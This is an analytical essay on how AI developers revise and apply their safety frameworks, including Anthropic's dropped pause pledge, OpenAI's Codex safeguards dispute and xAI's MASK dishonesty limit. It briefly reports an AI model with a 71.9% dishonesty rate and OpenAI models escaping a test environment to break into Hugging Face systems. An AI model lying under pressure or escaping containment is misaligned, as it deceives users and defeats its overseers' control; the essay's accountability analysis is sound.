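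It is harder to decide whether OpenAI announced the change. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing" its commitments on testing fine-tuned models, although he welcomed the update overall. In item six of the changelog, OpenAI said it was providing "more detail on our capability elicitation approach" and would consider a range of techniques for matching what a determined attacker could do. This tells readers where to look, but it suggests that testing had become more thorough, which is the wrong direction for this commitment. Under Zhu's rules, a change is partly announced when the developer identifies its class but gives a direction that doesn't fit. "Quietly" is therefore fair under the strict standard but not the lenient one. A harsher coder could call the change silent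 because the item never mentions fine-tuning, while a more generous one could call it announced because OpenAI stated the new standard.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post by the blogger thezvi, had already compared the same two documents without a codebook. It told readers not to rely on the changelog because it was incomplete. It also noted that OpenAI had stopped treating "unknown unknowns", dangers nobody has identified yet, as a category to prepare for. But a commitment can become weaker in Zhu's sense and still be a better rule. Thezvi liked the idea of tailoring tests to the access attackers are expected to have, with the caveat that the results then clear a model only for the conditions tested.

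This applies to whole frameworks too. Most of the changes Zhu counts in this revision are weakenings, and thezvi considered it a net step backwards. But ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judged the new version "clearly better" than the old, partly because its structure made more sense, while calling it underspecified and inadequate for misalignment. Zhu's tally can't settle that disagreement because it weights every commitment equally and doesn't count improvements in structure.

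### Redlines, changelogs and announcements

Zhu applied this procedure to twelve revisions by seven developers and produced 710 rows of coded commitments. Eight of the revisions had an account to check against. These eight contain 392 material changes, with a strict rate of 64% and a lenient rate of 30%.

| Revision | Form of account | Items listed | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
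|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Changelog | 11 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 3 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | Changelog | 12 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 3 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Changelog | 6 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Changelog | 7 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | Changelog | 6 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
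| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 3 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

A narrative account, usually an announcement post, is the least complete form. It is written to explain a decision, so most of it covers the reasons. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 is more than 14,000 words long, and much of it explains why the company was giving up commitments it would otherwise have had to keep alone. It still leaves out 27 of the 86 material changes entirely. One of these changes removed a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need more than the baseline safeguards. Anthropic also moved its security-audit commitments into a separate compliance document, but the account doesn't connect the two.

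Whoever writes a changelog at least sets out to list changes, but still chooses what counts as a change and how to group them, and one line can cover a dozen commitments. The strict rate is 61% for the five changelogs together and 70% for the three narratives. That difference could easily be chance. Zhu applied the "narrative" label to every possible set of three of the eight revisions, 56 sets in all, and found a gap at least as large in 13% of them.

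Zhu puts more weight on how many items the developer listed. Across the eight revisions, the correlation between the number of items and the strict rate is −0.58, so revisions with longer lists tended to leave a smaller share of changes unannounced. The correlation with the account's length in words is much weaker (−0.24). The evidence that longer lists help is thin, though the idea makes intuitive sense. Once Zhu divides the number of items by the number of material changes, the correlation drops to −0.13. Microsoft listed six items for 21 changes and OpenAI twelve for 42, which is the same ratio, but their strict rates are 86% and 57%. The content of the items probably matters more than their number.

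A redline avoids the problem because software produces it by comparing the two files, so nobody has to decide which changes are worth mentioning. Zhu gave the five redlined Anthropic revisions a rate of zero by definition and tested that on one of them, version 3.0 to 3.1. Anthropic's redline marks all five material changes in that revision. Without the redline, a reader relying on the changelog and the version history would have missed two of the five changes by the strict standard and one by the lenient standard. The one that Anthropic mentioned in neither place concerned which internal models it must cover in a Risk Report.

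The count of zero makes redlines look slightly better than they are. The marked-up copy of version 3.1 contains 15 edits, and a reader has to tell the nine that produce the material changes from the six that are editorial. For two of the five material changes, Zhu found that no text from Anthropic stated the direction of the change. A strict coder who held the redline to the same standard as a changelog would mark those two as only partly announced. A redline guarantees that a careful reader can find every change. Anthropic's version 3.0 had no redline, and the revision was so large that finding every change would have been a lot of work even with one. A changelog that stated the direction of each change would have helped even alongside a redline.

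Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a justification when they materially modify a framework. Their accounts of what changed have not become visibly more complete. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before that date and 67% for the five after it, though eight revisions are far too few to judge the law by. Still, a developer can justify a revision at length without listing what it changed, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

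### Which changes go missing

Excluding additions, Zhu found 306 material changes across all twelve revisions, including xAI's. In 230 of them, or 75%, the developer weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The share stays between 67% and 78% whichever company Zhu leaves out. Zhu counted partly strengthened commitments as weakened, but without those the share is still 70%.

The 75% figure covers only changes to existing commitments, so it does not mean that three-quarters of all material changes were weakenings. Developers also added 173 commitments in the same revisions. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up 48% of all material changes. Counting them all that way would be too generous, since a new clause can also be vague or permissive.

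Developers were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. By the strict standard, 70% of weakenings (130 of 187) and 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54) were silent. Removals were silent even more often, at 74%. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, all except Anthropic's first. Some of those seven are weak evidence, though. OpenAI's revision contains only two strengthened commitments, and Anthropic's version 3.0 has only four, with a gap of two percentage points.

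Under the lenient standard, developers failed to mention 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, so the gap is well within chance. But they were vaguer about weakenings, partly announcing 37% of them, compared with 22% of strengthenings. Microsoft, for example, wrote typically of "adjusting" its review schedule without saying in which direction.

The evidence suggests that when developers mention a weakened commitment, they are less likely to say that it got weaker than they are to say that a strengthened one got stronger. It doesn't show that they leave weakened commitments out of their accounts more often. Readers have reason to distrust verbs like "clarify", "adjust", "update" and "refine", and to check the old text wherever one of them appears. Governance commitments deserve particular attention because their strict rate of 78% is the highest of any category, compared with 46% for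 commitments about which risks the developer will evaluate.

### How solid the numbers are

The rates depend on how finely the coder divides the text. Suppose a developer clearly announces one change and mentions another, to a testing commitment, only in a vague line. The strict rate is one in two. If the coder splits the testing commitment into three, the rate becomes three in four, although the developer has done nothing different. Zhu reran the analysis with whole sections as the unit, which gave 170 units, a strict rate of 49% and a lenient rate of 20%. This method favors developers, because a single announced change makes the whole section count as announced. When Zhu counted a section as unannounced if most of its changes were unannounced, the strict rate was 58%. "About half to two-thirds" is therefore a fairer summary of the strict rate than 64%.

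The coding is the bigger worry. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, produced the first draft of all 710 rows. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and accepted the other 466 after checking 45 of them and changing one. Three new runs of the model disagreed with some of the codes, so Zhu rechecked the 249 disputed rows. The strict rate barely moved, from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mostly because Zhu reclassified silent changes as partly announced. After a drop that large, the lenient rate needs wide error bars, and the published confidence interval of 26% to 35% doesn't reflect uncertainty about the coding.

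Zhu also had two other Claude models code a sample of fifty rows. Their agreement with Zhu was excellent on whether a change was material and on its direction. On whether the developer had announced the change, agreement was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Almost all the disagreement was over the line between announced and partly announced. This has little effect on the overall strict rate, which was 52% and 55% under the two models' codes and 58% under Zhu's for the same rows. But the directional gap depends on that line. After Zhu's re-examination, the gap remained but shrank from 25 percentage points to 18.

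Another weakness is in the statistical test behind the gap. The test puts the probability of a difference this large arising by chance at about one in 45, but this assumes that every change is independent, and changes in one revision share an author and a changelog. Zhu warns that the same test overstates precision when it is used to compare changelogs with narratives, and the warning applies equally here.

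Zhu was the only human to code anything independently, and also wrote the codebook and had a hypothesis to confirm. The models used as coders all came from Anthropic, whose policy supplies two of the eight accounts. Nothing indicates that this biased the results, but coders from elsewhere would be reassuring. The released data include the passage, code and reasoning for each row, so readers can dispute individual coding decisions.

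Nobody has run the same analysis on another industry's standards. Airlines or chemical companies might describe changes to their safety manuals just as incompletely, or they might do far better. The 64% figure therefore shows that readers can't rely on AI developers' own accounts of their changes, but not that these developers are unusually secretive.

### Two explanations for the silence

Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the first, structural secrecy, to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. In a specialised organisation, each group sees its own work and nobody sees how all the departures from the rules add up. Similarly, the people who write the changelog for a revised framework could summarise the revision by theme without noticing some of the individual commitments that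 changed within each theme. This fits the large share of partly announced changes well, but it doesn't explain why weakenings would go unannounced more often than strengthenings.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan, and later Nils Brunsson, described decoupling, in which an organisation maintains a formal structure for outsiders to see while its actual work follows different rules. Such an organisation would advertise the safeguards it adds and say less about those it loosens. Zhu concludes that the directional gap fits decoupling and not structural secrecy.

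That conclusion seems too strong. If developers were managing appearances, they should omit weakened commitments from their accounts more often than strengthened ones, but on the lenient measure they hardly do. They should also be keen to announce additions, yet 62% of additions fail the strict test. xAI published no account even of its December 2025 revision, which mostly improved its commitments. Structural secrecy explains all of this more easily. It could also explain some of the directional gap if, as Zhu says is possible, the people who write changelogs tend to be those who championed the new safeguards.

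Both explanations could be true without anyone having meant to hide anything. Decoupling can develop through habit, as each writer picks the more flattering of two accurate descriptions. The findings also don't rule out that someone at one of these companies chose the word "clarify" to mislead. Showing that would require drafts, internal messages or testimony from the people who wrote the account, and Zhu's data contain only what the companies published.

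## Judging the reasons for a loosened commitment

Comparing two versions of a framework can prove that a developer weakened a promise, but not that it was wrong to do so. From outside, it can be hard to tell a promise that turned out to be a mistake from a good one that the developer sincerely made and later found too burdensome to keep.

### Why a sincere promise can fail

The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the difficulty in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a kidnapper who loses his nerve. The kidnapper would like to release his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence, but both know that the victim will have no reason to keep quiet once free. Schelling's solution is for the victim to hand over something damaging, such as a confession to some other crime, which the kidnapper could reveal if the victim talked.

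In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that well-meaning governments have the same problem. Suppose a government doesn't want houses on a flood plain and announces that it will never build flood defences there. If people build anyway, protecting them becomes the government's best choice, so people who foresee this ignore the announcement. The government learns nothing new and makes the best decision at each point, but it still ends up with the houses it wanted to prevent.

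An example with invented numbers shows how this applies to AI. A developer considers promising to pause for six months if a model becomes dangerous before its safeguards are ready. Making the promise would immediately gain it 25 points, in recruits and in goodwill from customers and regulators. The developer thinks it has a one in five chance of having to pause, which would lose it up to 80 points. The promise is worth making because the expected loss is at most 16 points, less than the 25 gained.

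Two years later the dangerous model arrives. The developer has already collected its 25 points, so they no longer affect its decision, which now depends on how close the nearest rival is.

| | Rival a year behind | Rival two months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Sales lost during the pause | 30 | 30 |
| Lead lost to the rival | 0 | 50 |
| Total cost of pausing | 30 | 80 |
| Trust lost by breaking the promise | 40 | 40 |
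| Safety lost by not pausing | 20 | 5 |
| Total cost of breaking the promise | 60 | 45 |
| Cheaper choice | Pause | Break the promise |

The close rival means the company loses more by pausing. It also makes the pause less useful, because an equally dangerous model will be on sale four months before the pause ends. The company would again lose less by pausing only if the loss of trust exceeded 75 points, and contracts or laws could add to that penalty.

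The developer also has two less damaging ways to avoid keeping its promise. It can drop the promise a year early, when no dangerous model is in the news and it might lose 15 points of trust instead of 40. Or it can decide that the model falls just short of the threshold, which does the developer almost no harm if no outsider can check. Both possibilities are relevant to Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

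### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready and temporary measures were not enough, Anthropic would replace it with a weaker model, or delete its weights if the problem was security. Anthropic expected to need these steps only rarely.

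Under a footnote to the amendment procedure, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

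*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, traces how this clause expanded. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic broadened it in version 2.0, in October 2024, so for the sixteen months before the rewrite the pledge already had an exception for a close and careless rival. But Anthropic would have had to use the exception openly, and it never announced that it had.

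### What replaced the pledge

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic promised to keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals did. It now only recommends other standards to the industry, including Security Level 4, the research organisation RAND's term for security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves.

Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover every public model and any internal model that poses significant extra risk, and explain why Anthropic believes the benefits justify going ahead. An outside reviewer must examine any heavily redacted report that covers a model able to speed up AI research dramatically. Anthropic said it would "strive to avoid" lowering a goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap simply because it had failed to reach it.

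Press accounts that Anthropic had dropped its pause pledge were nearly right, but an appendix to version 3.0 still commits the company to delay highly capable models in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. Neither situation holds if even one careless competitor is close to having such a model. In the invented example, this amounts to keeping the promise for the first column and withdrawing it for the second.

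The old escape clause covered much the same ground, but Williams and Freund point out that the default if nobody acts has changed from caution to proceeding. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if others fell short. Under the new one, it starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic loosened promises about future models. As Williams and Freund stress, it did not lower any safeguard already in place. It also kept its Responsible Scaling Officer, its channel for staff to report violations, its ban on agreements that would stop employees from raising safety concerns, and a roughly annual outside review of whether it follows its own procedures.

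### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic's central argument is that the danger depends on what all developers do together, so if a careful company paused while careless ones continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same case when he told *Time* that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Duffy and Eadicicco reported for CNN in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*.

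This depends on how other companies would react to a pause. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted others to act. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, expects that in the current political climate, a company that stopped alone would look alarmist and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire. Neither side could cite a real pause in February 2026, and Anthropic itself wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

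Anthropic also argued that it might be unable to meet its own higher standards. It quoted RAND's judgment that Security Level 5, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, is "currently not possible". Karnofsky thought there was a reasonable chance that Anthropic's models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to secure them against state-backed attackers by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down by a similar amount.

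The quotation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the next standard in the old policy corresponded to Level 4, not Level 5. Still, Anthropic had warned in version 2.2 that its highest AI research threshold might need more than Level 4. Even if the required security was very difficult to achieve, the pledge committed Anthropic to stop if it couldn't achieve it. If the security is infeasible, that is a reason to drop the pledge only if pausing is also unacceptable, which depends on the argument about rivals.

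Karnofsky's most distinctive argument is that the old policy discouraged honest assessments of risk. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop work, at enormous cost and, Karnofsky believed, with little benefit to the public. Staff therefore felt pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous ability or that the safeguards were good enough. Karnofsky had felt this pressure personally but did not think it had led the company to make unreasonable decisions. Such conclusions are the easy way out described in the invented example, and a harsher penalty for breaking the promise would make them more attractive.

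That is a strong argument against letting a company assess itself under a rule with a drastic consequence, but a weaker one for removing the consequence, since Anthropic could instead have let someone else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky argued that few organisations have the expertise to make that decision and no ties to Anthropic, and that a poor reviewer with access to secret information could do damage that would be hard to correct in public.

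In November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its AI research threshold. This gives Karnofsky's argument some support, since the company had less to lose by saying so under the new rules. But misleading investors in a stock market filing carries legal penalties, so the lighter policy may not be the reason Anthropic made the statement.

### The case for flexible frameworks

Anthropic had also learned, by trying to follow its policy, that crossing a threshold might not give the world the clear evidence of danger the company had hoped for. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they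 finish.

Karnofsky thinks binding commitments help when a company can predict what will be good for safety, and do harm when it can't. Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment rules worked well because they set a difficult goal that the company could reach. They gave many teams a shared reason to build filters against requests for help with weapons, and Karnofsky doubts that the company would have made its models so resistant to misuse without them. The security rules pushed the company to build up its security capacity, but also concentrated effort on preventing the theft of model weights, possibly at the expense of ordinary security work that would have protected against more kinds of attack.

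From this, Karnofsky concludes that people should judge each revision on its merits, without a presumption against loosening. Kydland and Prescott's result matters most here, because a government that judges flood defences on their merits every time will build them every time. A rule that a developer follows only when it still seems best adds little to the developer's ordinary judgment, and nobody else can plan around it. However, everyone in the flood example knows from the start what a good rule would be, and AI developers often don't. Karnofsky's case is stronger when the right rule was harder to foresee.

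### How outsiders judged the change

Williams and Freund reacted negatively to the policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly and offer something else. They preferred the last, partly because they had always doubted that the company would pause. They also thought that using the escape clause would tempt Anthropic to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't.

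That temptation remains, because Anthropic may still make the same argument in a Risk Report, although both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report that relies heavily on it. Williams and Freund also objected that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals or board approval before deploying very capable models, and that it still largely judges its own progress. They argued that if only regulation can solve the problem, the company should campaign for it harder than it had. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reporting.

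People who had taken the pledge at face value were angrier. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company so that it couldn't back out later. He considered the rewrite a broken promise, even if the text had always allowed it. Karnofsky had partly answered this kind of complaint in advance, conceding that it had been easy to get the impression that the policy was binding and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

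The complaint deserves weight because the company benefited from the impression. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. If the pause pledge was one of those practices, the company has kept the benefit of a promise it no longer makes. Pointing to a footnote that most people never read does not fully answer the complaint of someone who changed jobs because of the headline.

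The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade nine companies, found that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. According to the institute, reviewers called this "moving goalposts" and argued that it had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The index advised Anthropic to reverse the change, although it gave the company the index's highest grade, a C+.

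Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that prominent panel members share its concerns. Those views matter little for the finding that four companies loosened their pledges, which anyone can check against the texts, including OpenAI's clause on rivals, but they matter more for judging how much damage the changes did. Stuart Russell, a panel member, wrote that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That goes further than version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in which the company reserved the right to proceed in a dangerous race but did not announce a plan to release unsafe models.

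The timing of version 3.0 also raised suspicion. It appeared in the same week that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to end a $200 million Pentagon contract unless Anthropic relaxed its safeguards. A source told CNN that the company would not give way on AI-controlled weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Duffy and Eadicicco reported that it was unclear whether the threat and the new version were related. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, so it can't have originated with the ultimatum, but it is unknown whether the ultimatum affected the publication date.

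### Slowing down without a promise

In September, seven months after the rewrite, Anthropic's chief executive began to argue that companies must slow their improvement of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Anthropic acted on this alone in November, postponing the general release of new advanced models and moving the start of its next training run from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

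According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, Anthropic was moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring. It might extend the six-week delay in training its next model if it was unhappy with its progress by January, but smaller research projects would continue during the delay. Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that Amodei had also defended the company's record in October, saying it had held back its Mythos model for four months on safety grounds.

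These delays weaken the claim that one company can't usefully slow down alone, but they don't refute it, because six weeks is much less than the years Karnofsky thought state-proof security might take. The evidence on cost is also mixed. Amodei still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and Scripps News quotes the same essay on "costly delays". Yet *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day's trading in a company that had been public for less than two weeks is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors saw the delay as a disaster.

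The episode supports the case for flexibility in one respect, since Anthropic slowed down although no rule required it to. But nobody could have counted on this in February or can count on it next time. Amodei also writes that the company would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no explanation of why Amodei would notice that this had happened, or would then stop. The promise to stop has no threshold, test or date, so an outsider could never show that Anthropic had broken it.

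### Testing a developer's reasons

Good reasons for loosening a commitment usually include something the developer has learned since making it. Anthropic's experience with biological tests qualifies, because Anthropic had to run the tests to discover how ambiguous the results would be. RAND's warning about Security Level 5 doesn't qualify, because it appeared in a 2024 report that Anthropic cited as security guidance in version 2.2, which repeated the pledge. A reader can often check this in a few minutes by comparing the date of the evidence with the date of the last version that contained the pledge.

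It also matters how close a change comes to a release, or to the point where the promise would start to constrain the company. A change made a week before a safeguard is due, like Anthropic's edit to its security footnote in May 2025, needs much stronger evidence than one made years ahead. Version 3.0 does fairly well on timing, since Anthropic rewrote the policy before it thought any model had reached the higher thresholds. But early changes attract less attention, and this one was not very early. Nine months later, Anthropic said it had met its AI research threshold. Under version 2.2, a model at the corresponding level would have needed security at least strong enough to stop state-level thieves.

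A substitute safeguard should protect against the same danger as the promise it replaces. A pause keeps a dangerous model from being trained or used, whereas a Risk Report describes how dangerous the model is. METR's review of the August edition showed that these reports are useful, but they restrain the company only if somebody acts on them. The conditional delays in the appendix are closer substitutes, but they don't apply in the situation that worried Anthropic, a close race with careless rivals.

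Advance notice gives employees, customers and regulators a chance to object while the old promise is still in force. Anthropic did poorly on this. Karnofsky spent about a year pushing for the change and showed drafts to some people privately, but the company announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect. By Zhu's strict count, its account of the changes clearly identified only a third of the material ones. In version 2.2, Anthropic had promised to update the public text before a change took effect, but version 3.0 lets it publish the same day. No threshold had been crossed yet, so it could have published a draft and waited two months with little downside.

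The most revealing test is whether the developer could have foreseen its reason when it made the promise. Competition was foreseeable. Anthropic anticipated reckless rivals in the 2023 text and close, careless ones in 2024, and wrote down what it would do in each case. It is reasonable to expect such a developer to use its exception and accept the attached duties, which were to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the government to act. Anthropic carried versions of both duties over into its Risk Reports but removed the promise that the exception had qualified. When a developer drops a commitment because of the pressure it was meant to withstand, the reason may be sincere and even correct, but it applies equally to every other promise that the same pressure will make hard to keep.

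## Checking whether a commitment was changed in practice without being rewritten

A developer under that kind of pressure can also keep the wording of a promise and release a model that doesn't meet it. The evidence is in what the company publishes with the model, usually a system card or model card, which reports test results and safeguards.

### Comparing a release with the framework

A reader starts with the framework in force on the release date and finds the trigger, meaning the event or test result that makes a commitment apply. The reader then checks what action the framework requires, how strongly the requirement is worded, and whether there are exceptions. The system card should contain evidence that the company took that action or an explanation of why it didn't have to.

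Copying the explanation out next to the requirement makes it easier to see whether the explanation depends on a condition that the requirement doesn't mention. The explanations for three disputed releases by xAI, OpenAI and Google in 2025 and 2026 depended on such conditions. Gallagher describes all three for the Midas Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The group campaigns on this issue, so the companies' own documents are better evidence wherever they are public.

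### xAI's limit on dishonesty

The xAI case is the simplest because the commitment contained a number. In its framework of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) said it would deploy a system only if the system's dishonesty rate was "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a benchmark for lying under pressure.

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days later, reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9% and doesn't mention the limit. The company explained that it had built the model for coding and didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns".

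The framework made no exception for coding models. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the blogger ailabwatch objected that the limit applied "full stop". The explanation is also hard to reconcile with another passage in the card, where xAI says it ran most of its usual tests because people can use the model for general chat. Gallagher adds that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when the model acts on its own, as coding agents do.

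xAI does have a possible defence in the framework's introduction, which describes thresholds that the company "may utilize". But the sentence that sets the limit has no "may" in it, and a deployment condition that the company can skip whenever it likes isn't much of a condition. This looks like a plain breach.

The model may not have been dangerous. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. The episode is better evidence of how xAI treated its own rule than of how dangerous the model was.

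The framework also didn't specify whether models should be tested with reasoning on or off, and the result can depend on that setting. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page for a later xAI model, lists a dishonesty rate of 47% with reasoning on and 63% with it off, so the model passes only with reasoning on.

### OpenAI's safeguards against misalignment

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, depends on how to read a table in the company's April 2025 framework. The table lists the risks of each dangerous capability in one column and the safeguards in the next. For a model with High capability in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and attaches no other condition.

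The risks column does contain one. It describes a model that gets around OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as the company's first release to be treated as High in cybersecurity. The model had passed the preset thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model was High but couldn't rule it out, so as a precaution it announced that it was "activating the associated safeguards".

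Much further down, OpenAI conceded that its monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment. The monitoring took place after the event, so it could not prevent harm. In a note, the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy. It promised to clarify this in future versions.

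Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and thereby California's AI safety law. Nathan Calvin of Encode, another advocacy group, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said that it had found no long-range autonomy in indirect tests and that its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

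OpenAI's reading is more reasonable than its critics allow, because the framework calls the safeguards "risk-specific" and the risk these safeguards address includes the condition about autonomy. OpenAI's decision to go without a Safeguards Report is harder to defend. The framework lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims that can show a model is safe from misalignment, and names tests of long-range autonomy as the evidence, so a lack of autonomy is something to demonstrate in the report rather than a reason to skip it.

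OpenAI also admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The same card reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found that the model was still producing new results on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. That isn't the same as running a whole attack unaided, but it is some evidence of long-range autonomy, and it should have made OpenAI less sure that the model lacked it. OpenAI assumed the worst when it was uncertain about the model's hacking ability, but when it was uncertain about autonomy, it assumed that the safeguards weren't needed.

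The question arose again in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, reportedly after working independently for days. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asking "where are the safeguards now". Johnston's question was fair because the models appeared to meet even the condition that OpenAI had read into its framework in February.

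### Google's unpublished evaluations

On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer before answering. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, as Gallagher quotes it, Google promises evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

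The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group followed up, the spokesperson added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these had shown the model to be safe. Seven days later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a separate model card for it. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. This is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial.

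Google's first answer was about which underlying model it used, but the quoted promise concerns performance, whatever causes it to rise. It is hard to judge from these scores how much performance rose, because longer reasoning could account for some of the gap. If the second answer is true, Google may have kept its promise, because the quoted words commit it to evaluating an update, not to publishing the results. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, so this case belongs in a record of commitments as "unverified" rather than "broken".

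Many other commitments would end up in the same column. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises the companies began making to the US government in 2023. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

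These figures measure what companies had disclosed by that date. A zero means the search found no adequate public evidence; it does not show that the company broke its word. Except on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish such evidence. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero, but a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it in detail.

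Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment specify what evidence would show that a company has met it. If Google had promised to publish the date and result of each new evaluation, outsiders could have quickly checked whether it kept its commitment.

### Words that leave the decision to the developer

In the OpenAI and Google disputes, the wording gave the company room to decide whether its promise applied. Similar phrases appear throughout the frameworks.

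| Wording | Framework | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" | OpenAI | Whether the framework covers a release at all |
| "large-scale internal deployment" | OpenAI | How much use by staff calls for misalignment safeguards |
| "sufficiently minimize" | OpenAI | Whether the safeguards are good enough |
| "material increase in performance" | Google DeepMind | Whether an update needs new evaluations |
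| "may utilize" | xAI | Whether to apply a given threshold or procedure |

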